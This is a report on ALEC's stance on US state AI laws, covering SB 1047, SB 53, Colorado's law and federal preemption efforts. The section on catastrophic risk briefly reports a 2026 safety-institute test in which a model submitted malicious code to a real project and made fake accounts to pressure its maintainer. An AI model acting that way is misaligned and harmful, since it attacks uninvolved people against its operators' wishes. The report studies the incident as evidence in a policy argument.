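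Enforcement may be weak, because only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the violation, and the legislature budgeted for the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee. The replacement is also harder on small organisations in one respect, because it applies to organisations of any size, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*.

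The two sides were still fighting over the implementing rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that duties under the rules start at least 12 months after final publication, and complained that the attorney general's department had published no figures on compliance costs. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

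### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, concerned much rarer and larger harms. The version that California's legislature passed in August 2024 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models modified with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

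SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The term also covered comparable harm from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

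The attorney general could seek fines when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the first fine could reach $10 million.

### ALEC's claims and the amended bill

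ALEC Action (2024) and representatives of eight organisations sent the California legislature a letter on 14 June 2024, before the final amendments to SB 1047. In its summary, ALEC Action warns that developers could face criminal as well as civil liability merely because bad actors might abuse their models.

The criminal part of this claim had some basis in June. The bill then required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that no developer could foresee every harm from every app built on its model. But perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so a developer would not have committed it by making an honest mistake or because a criminal abused its model. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August. Civil liability remained, but a chance of abuse alone did not trigger the large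 fines.

Morabito wrote in his Orange County Register op-ed, *California Threatens to Kill AI with Shortsighted Regulations*, that SB 1047 would have made developers certify that criminals "could never" misuse their tools to cause critical harm. The final bill required reasonable care, a standard that courts apply to drivers and manufacturers without expecting them to prevent every accident. Morabito could have used the final text, since he wrote the op-ed after the governor had vetoed the bill.

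He also wrote that SB 1047 "functionally bans open-source AI models such as Meta's Llama 3". Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 40 per cent of the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered it.

A better argument concerned future open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Wiener's amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on a substantial modification responsible for the result. The original developer remained responsible for cheaper modifications. The bill could therefore have stopped a developer from publishing the weights of a very large and dangerous model, but it would not have banned open source in general.

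Opponents of SB 1047 included prominent AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Fortune (2024) reported that they thought its language was vague and wanted rules on how people use AI instead of on the models. Wiener replied that the largest laboratories had already promised to do safety testing and that the bill would hold them to it. He also called the bill light-touch. Its thresholds spared most start-ups, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which counts against the theory that it would entrench the largest companies. In an opinion piece for CalMatters (2024), a young supporter cited a poll in which 82 per cent of Californians backed the bill's core provisions. The results of such polls depend heavily on how the question describes the bill, since few respondents have read it.

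Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, but he said that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Morabito welcomed the veto, but Newsom's objection about high-risk settings and critical decisions fits poorly with ALEC's position, since Colorado had tried to regulate critical decisions in sensitive settings.

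A year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which relies mainly on transparency. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The New York law sets a 72-hour reporting deadline.

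Both laws conflict with ALEC's principles because they single out a technology and impose duties before any harm occurs. ALEC's specific complaints about SB 1047 mostly don't apply to them. Neither law requires developers to certify that criminals cannot misuse their models, and publishing a safety framework is close to the voluntary transparency that ALEC recommended in 2023. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether catastrophic risk is real enough to justify making that transparency compulsory.

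### Is catastrophic risk science fiction?

Morabito told the Wisconsin task force in 2023 to ignore "unfounded science-fiction references", saying that AI is not alive, sentient or generally intelligent and still makes many mistakes. He quoted Ng's view that overhyped fears of extinction were doing harm by encouraging bad regulation. The 2026 toolkit makes nearly the same argument and adds that human oversight will remain essential for the foreseeable future.

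Sentience has little to do with the danger, because a system doesn't need feelings to find a weakness in a power company's software. Most arguments for catastrophic risk concern what future systems could do and whether people could control them. An unreliable chatbot may be harmless, but an unreliable system with access to other people's computers can do damage through its mistakes. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their signatures don't prove the risk is real, but they make it hard to call the concern "unfounded" without engaging with the arguments.

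Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can no longer be seen as merely an error-prone tool. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful, so ignorance of the harm doesn't seem to explain the behaviour.

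The researchers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, and the institute found that no harm resulted. The incident is good evidence that a current model can act against an outsider in ways its operators do not want. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require a system to defeat determined human resistance on a vast scale. It also doesn't settle whether SB 1047 was justified. The bill would have required developers to test for critical harms, but a government test found this behaviour without it, and the damage was far below $500 million.

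On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. Morabito had said in the same Wisconsin testimony that malicious actors would use AI to launch "increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks". Hacking a water company is already a crime, but criminal law works only if the police can identify and reach the attackers, many of whom may be abroad.

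The FBI's warning also shows that attacks on infrastructure, which SB 1047 was meant to prevent, were a realistic concern. The bill would have done little about attacks using models below its thresholds, as Newsom complained, but more about attacks that relied on a frontier model whose developer had neglected its safeguards.

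## Does ALEC want Congress to block state AI laws?

Morabito wants states to stop passing laws like Colorado's and California's. The quickest way to stop them would be for Congress to bar states from regulating AI, which it considered doing in 2025. In its published documents, ALEC has neither supported nor opposed that proposal or the executive order President Trump signed after it failed. Many of ALEC's closest allies campaigned openly for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

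### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems in interstate commerce (quoted in Poynter, 2025).

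MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* explains that the ban exempted generally applicable laws and laws that promote AI development. The House also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. States could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but Colorado could not have enforced its special duties on employers who use AI in hiring.

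The Senate can pass this kind of budget bill by a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern money. Senators therefore linked the ban to federal grants under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, so that states would risk funding if they enforced their AI laws. The amount of funding at risk was in dispute.

Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas, both Republicans, then drafted a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers, according to Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), a critical statement from a consumer group. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which might have undone much of the exemption. Blackburn dropped the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to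 delete the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 on 1 July, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

### The executive order and its results

That December, Trump wrote in a post that "There must be only One Rulebook," according to LexisNexis' *Will Trump's Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025). On 11 December he signed an order telling the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and required agencies to consider attaching conditions to their grants, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. It also threatened some BEAD broadband funding for states with such laws.

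An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* predicted that the order would probably not change the outcome of any lawsuit, since judges would still have to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

In April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, arguing that the state violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The department said the law made companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law before any court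 ruled on it. The Associated Press left out the Colorado case when it reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state AI law or withholding money. The story ran on ABC News as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

In August the Justice Department filed a statement in another xAI case, which challenges Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the ban. But it argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry. Those arguments are hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

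In July, the Federal Trade Commission also asked for comments on a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed its law by then. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it was still unclear in late November whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted. The Justice Department created a second AI task force that month, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

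Meanwhile, states had introduced more AI bills by June than in 2025, some of them from Republicans, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of the most advanced models hire independent auditors, and the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. In November, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

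The order doesn't seem to have deterred many legislators, but the Associated Press found that lawmakers had retreated from broad attempts to regulate AI, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them. The narrower bills are closer to what Morabito wants, and they came about mainly through state politics.

### What Morabito and ALEC have said

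Morabito wrote ALEC's *How States Can Help President Trump Usher in a Golden Age* (2025) in the first weeks of Trump's second term, months before the House passed the moratorium. He said state and local governments should play "an important role" in Trump's agenda by building expertise, enforcing existing law and removing barriers to AI. He criticised California and Colorado, but he proposed that more states follow Utah and didn't mention preemption.

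On a podcast later that year, Morabito said ALEC's goal was to "empower states and make decisions closer to local communities", according to ALEC. The remark was about ALEC's general mission, so it is weak evidence of opposition to the moratorium. ALEC's list of technology articles from that period has headlines on app-store age checks, cryptocurrency and TikTok, but none on the moratorium, though an article or interview may have mentioned it.

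Morabito covered both measures in one paragraph of the February 2026 toolkit, in a note on federal policy. He reported that Congress had debated how far to preempt "the growing 50-state patchwork", that one proposal had failed and that Trump had signed an order. He did not say whether Congress should try again. His wording leans towards the administration, which is a change of tone from early 2025, but it isn't an endorsement. He wrote that the task force would challenge "problematic" state laws and that Colorado's law was meant to combat "supposed" algorithmic discrimination.

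The news report *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) said ALEC had suggested that inconsistent state rules could complicate interstate commerce. Morabito's note on federal policy mentions interstate commerce only as a ground on which the task force might sue.

ALEC's allies supported preemption much more directly. Americans for Tax Reform endorsed the moratorium in 2025. In January 2026 more than 40 organisations signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter asking Congress for temporary preemption. The signatories included NetChoice, R Street, the Abundance Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which had drafted ALEC's tax act. Of these four, all but R Street also signed a March letter, published by Independent Women (2026),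 supporting the White House's proposals for a national AI law.

Neither ALEC nor ALEC Action signed either letter. This doesn't show that they objected, since organisations decline to sign letters for many reasons. But ALEC Action lobbies openly for bills it likes, as it did for New Hampshire's right-to-compute bill that April, and it does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium or the order.

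Two of ALEC's model policies come closer to a position. The toolkit says that the tax act calls on Congress to prohibit discriminatory AI taxes "at the federal level". This could mean only that Congress shouldn't impose such taxes itself, or it could mean that Congress should forbid states to impose them, as it did for taxes on internet access in 1998. Forbidding states to impose them would preempt state law in one narrow field. The 2023 resolution says that any federal AI rules should come from Congress, so ALEC has more reason to object to the order and the trade commission's statement than to the moratorium.

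### What the bill counts prove

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of 50 different sets of rules. ALEC's own counts, as Morabito gives them in the toolkit, are often the kind of evidence they rely on:

| Year | AI bills introduced | States | Became law | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 130 | 23 | at least 20 | at least 15% |
| 2024 | over 600 | at least 45 | nearly 100 | under 17% |
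| 2025 | well over 1,000 | 50 | about 118 | under 12% |

The number of bills grew roughly eightfold in two years, but the number of new laws rose by only about a fifth between 2024 and 2025. Companies don't have to comply with bills. They may pay lobbyists to track them, and the uncertainty may delay an investment, but that costs much less than redesigning a product. Some advocates don't clearly distinguish bills from laws. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank that signed the January letter, wrote that state and local governments had "introduced more than 1,000 AI-related laws" in 2025.

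Even the number of enacted laws is a poor measure of the burden on companies. ALEC's 2023 count included bills to study AI, bills to regulate it, and bills on deepfakes. A law that sets up a study committee costs a company nothing, and a law against sexual deepfakes, which ALEC itself recommends, mostly binds the people who make or spread them. The totals also depend on definitions, as Morabito acknowledges. His early 2025 article put the number of 2024 bills at nearly 700.

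How many laws impose duties on companies, and how much those duties conflict, matters more. California's and New York's frontier model laws are similar enough that one safety document might largely satisfy both. A single demanding law in a large state could cost companies more than dozens of minor ones.

The January letter warns that a patchwork of state laws raises compliance costs, and also that a few states could set "de facto national standards". These complaints are in tension, because if companies everywhere follow California's rules, they face one standard, and most of the cost of complying with different rules disappears. The better objection is then that Californians would be making rules for people who cannot vote in California.

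### Interstate commerce and federalism

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states, and Congress could almost certainly use this power to preempt state AI laws. It is much less clear whether courts should strike down such laws without an act of Congress. Courts have long held that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not legislated.

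An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, applies this to the training of AI models. Laboratories do not train a separate model for each state, so one state's training rules may change the product for the whole country. The main obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers must raise pigs for pork sold in the state. The article argues that AI is different because a farmer can raise some pigs to California's standards and sell the rest elsewhere, which is harder to do with a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

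This is a reasonable argument against state rules on training. It works less well against rules on use, since a Colorado employer can change how it screens applicants without anyone retraining a model. It also works less well against laws that mainly require developers to publish documents. xAI made a commerce argument, among others, against Colorado's law, but the state rewrote the law before the court could rule. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026), Ropes & Gray expected the administration's legal theories to face significant obstacles.

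State officials objected mainly to losing their power to act. In June 2025, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, 130 of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the moratorium, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, made the same request. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislators of both parties, called the plan misguided and said it undermined state authority (NCSL, 2025).

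MacKenzie reported in *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium* that Republican legislators from six states also held a press conference against the moratorium. The six included Utah and Montana, whose laws ALEC had used or would soon use as templates. According to MLex, the speakers argued that the Constitution leaves such powers to the states. They also said Congress had shown it could not be the only rule-maker by failing to pass a privacy law or update its old internet laws.

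Dozens of the 130 Republicans who signed the June letter were probably ALEC members. Most of ALEC's roughly 2,000 members are Republicans, and the country has about 4,000 Republican state legislators, so the number would be lower only if ALEC's members were much less likely than other Republicans to sign. This is an estimate, because ALEC doesn't publish a full list of members. But it suggests ALEC had a practical reason to stay silent, since a clear position either way would have put it at odds with some of its own legislators or with many of its allies.

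Attorneys general were less opposed to federal law itself. In November 2025, 36 of them from both parties opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Ten months later, 26 attorneys general, again from both parties, asked Congress to set up a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). The moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

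Free-market supporters of preemption reply that federalism has always included a national market that individual states may not control. Adam Thierer, who signed the January letter for R Street, has made this argument for the moratorium, and he cited his essay on the subject in testimony to a House committee in September 2025. Morabito does not address the question in his early 2025 article or his toolkit.

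ALEC could adopt Thierer's reply without contradicting its past positions. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, Morabito's model for light-touch policy, was a federal law that overrode many state and local restrictions. ALEC also accepts state limits on local control, since its Right to Compute Act would bind counties and cities. But a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws would have been a large exception to ALEC's stated commitment to federalism.

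### What would be left of ALEC's models?

The 2025 moratorium would not have blocked most of the model acts in the toolkit. The anti-discrimination act applies to every technology, the AI office would help companies test products, and the right to compute restricts governments rather than AI. The moratorium's exemption for criminal penalties would have covered the criminal parts of the deepfake acts. The moratorium would have been more likely to block ALEC's 2026 draft on mental-health chatbots, because the draft imposes a disclosure duty specifically on AI products.

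However, the moratorium would have made the acts that survived it less necessary. States would have had little need to ban special AI taxes, or to subject AI regulations to strict scrutiny, if they couldn't enforce those taxes or regulations. The right to compute would still have mattered for data centres, which the moratorium would not have protected from ordinary zoning.

Congress has since moved towards narrower proposals. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State lawmakers wrote to Congress again to oppose it.

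Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would preserve generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. The act would leave nearly all of ALEC's model legislation intact, but it would put new state laws like the Illinois audit requirement at risk.

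But in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Her version is more likely to advance in the House after Democrats take control in January 2027. Her approach could be worse for ALEC than no federal law, because developers would have new federal duties and states could still impose stricter rules.
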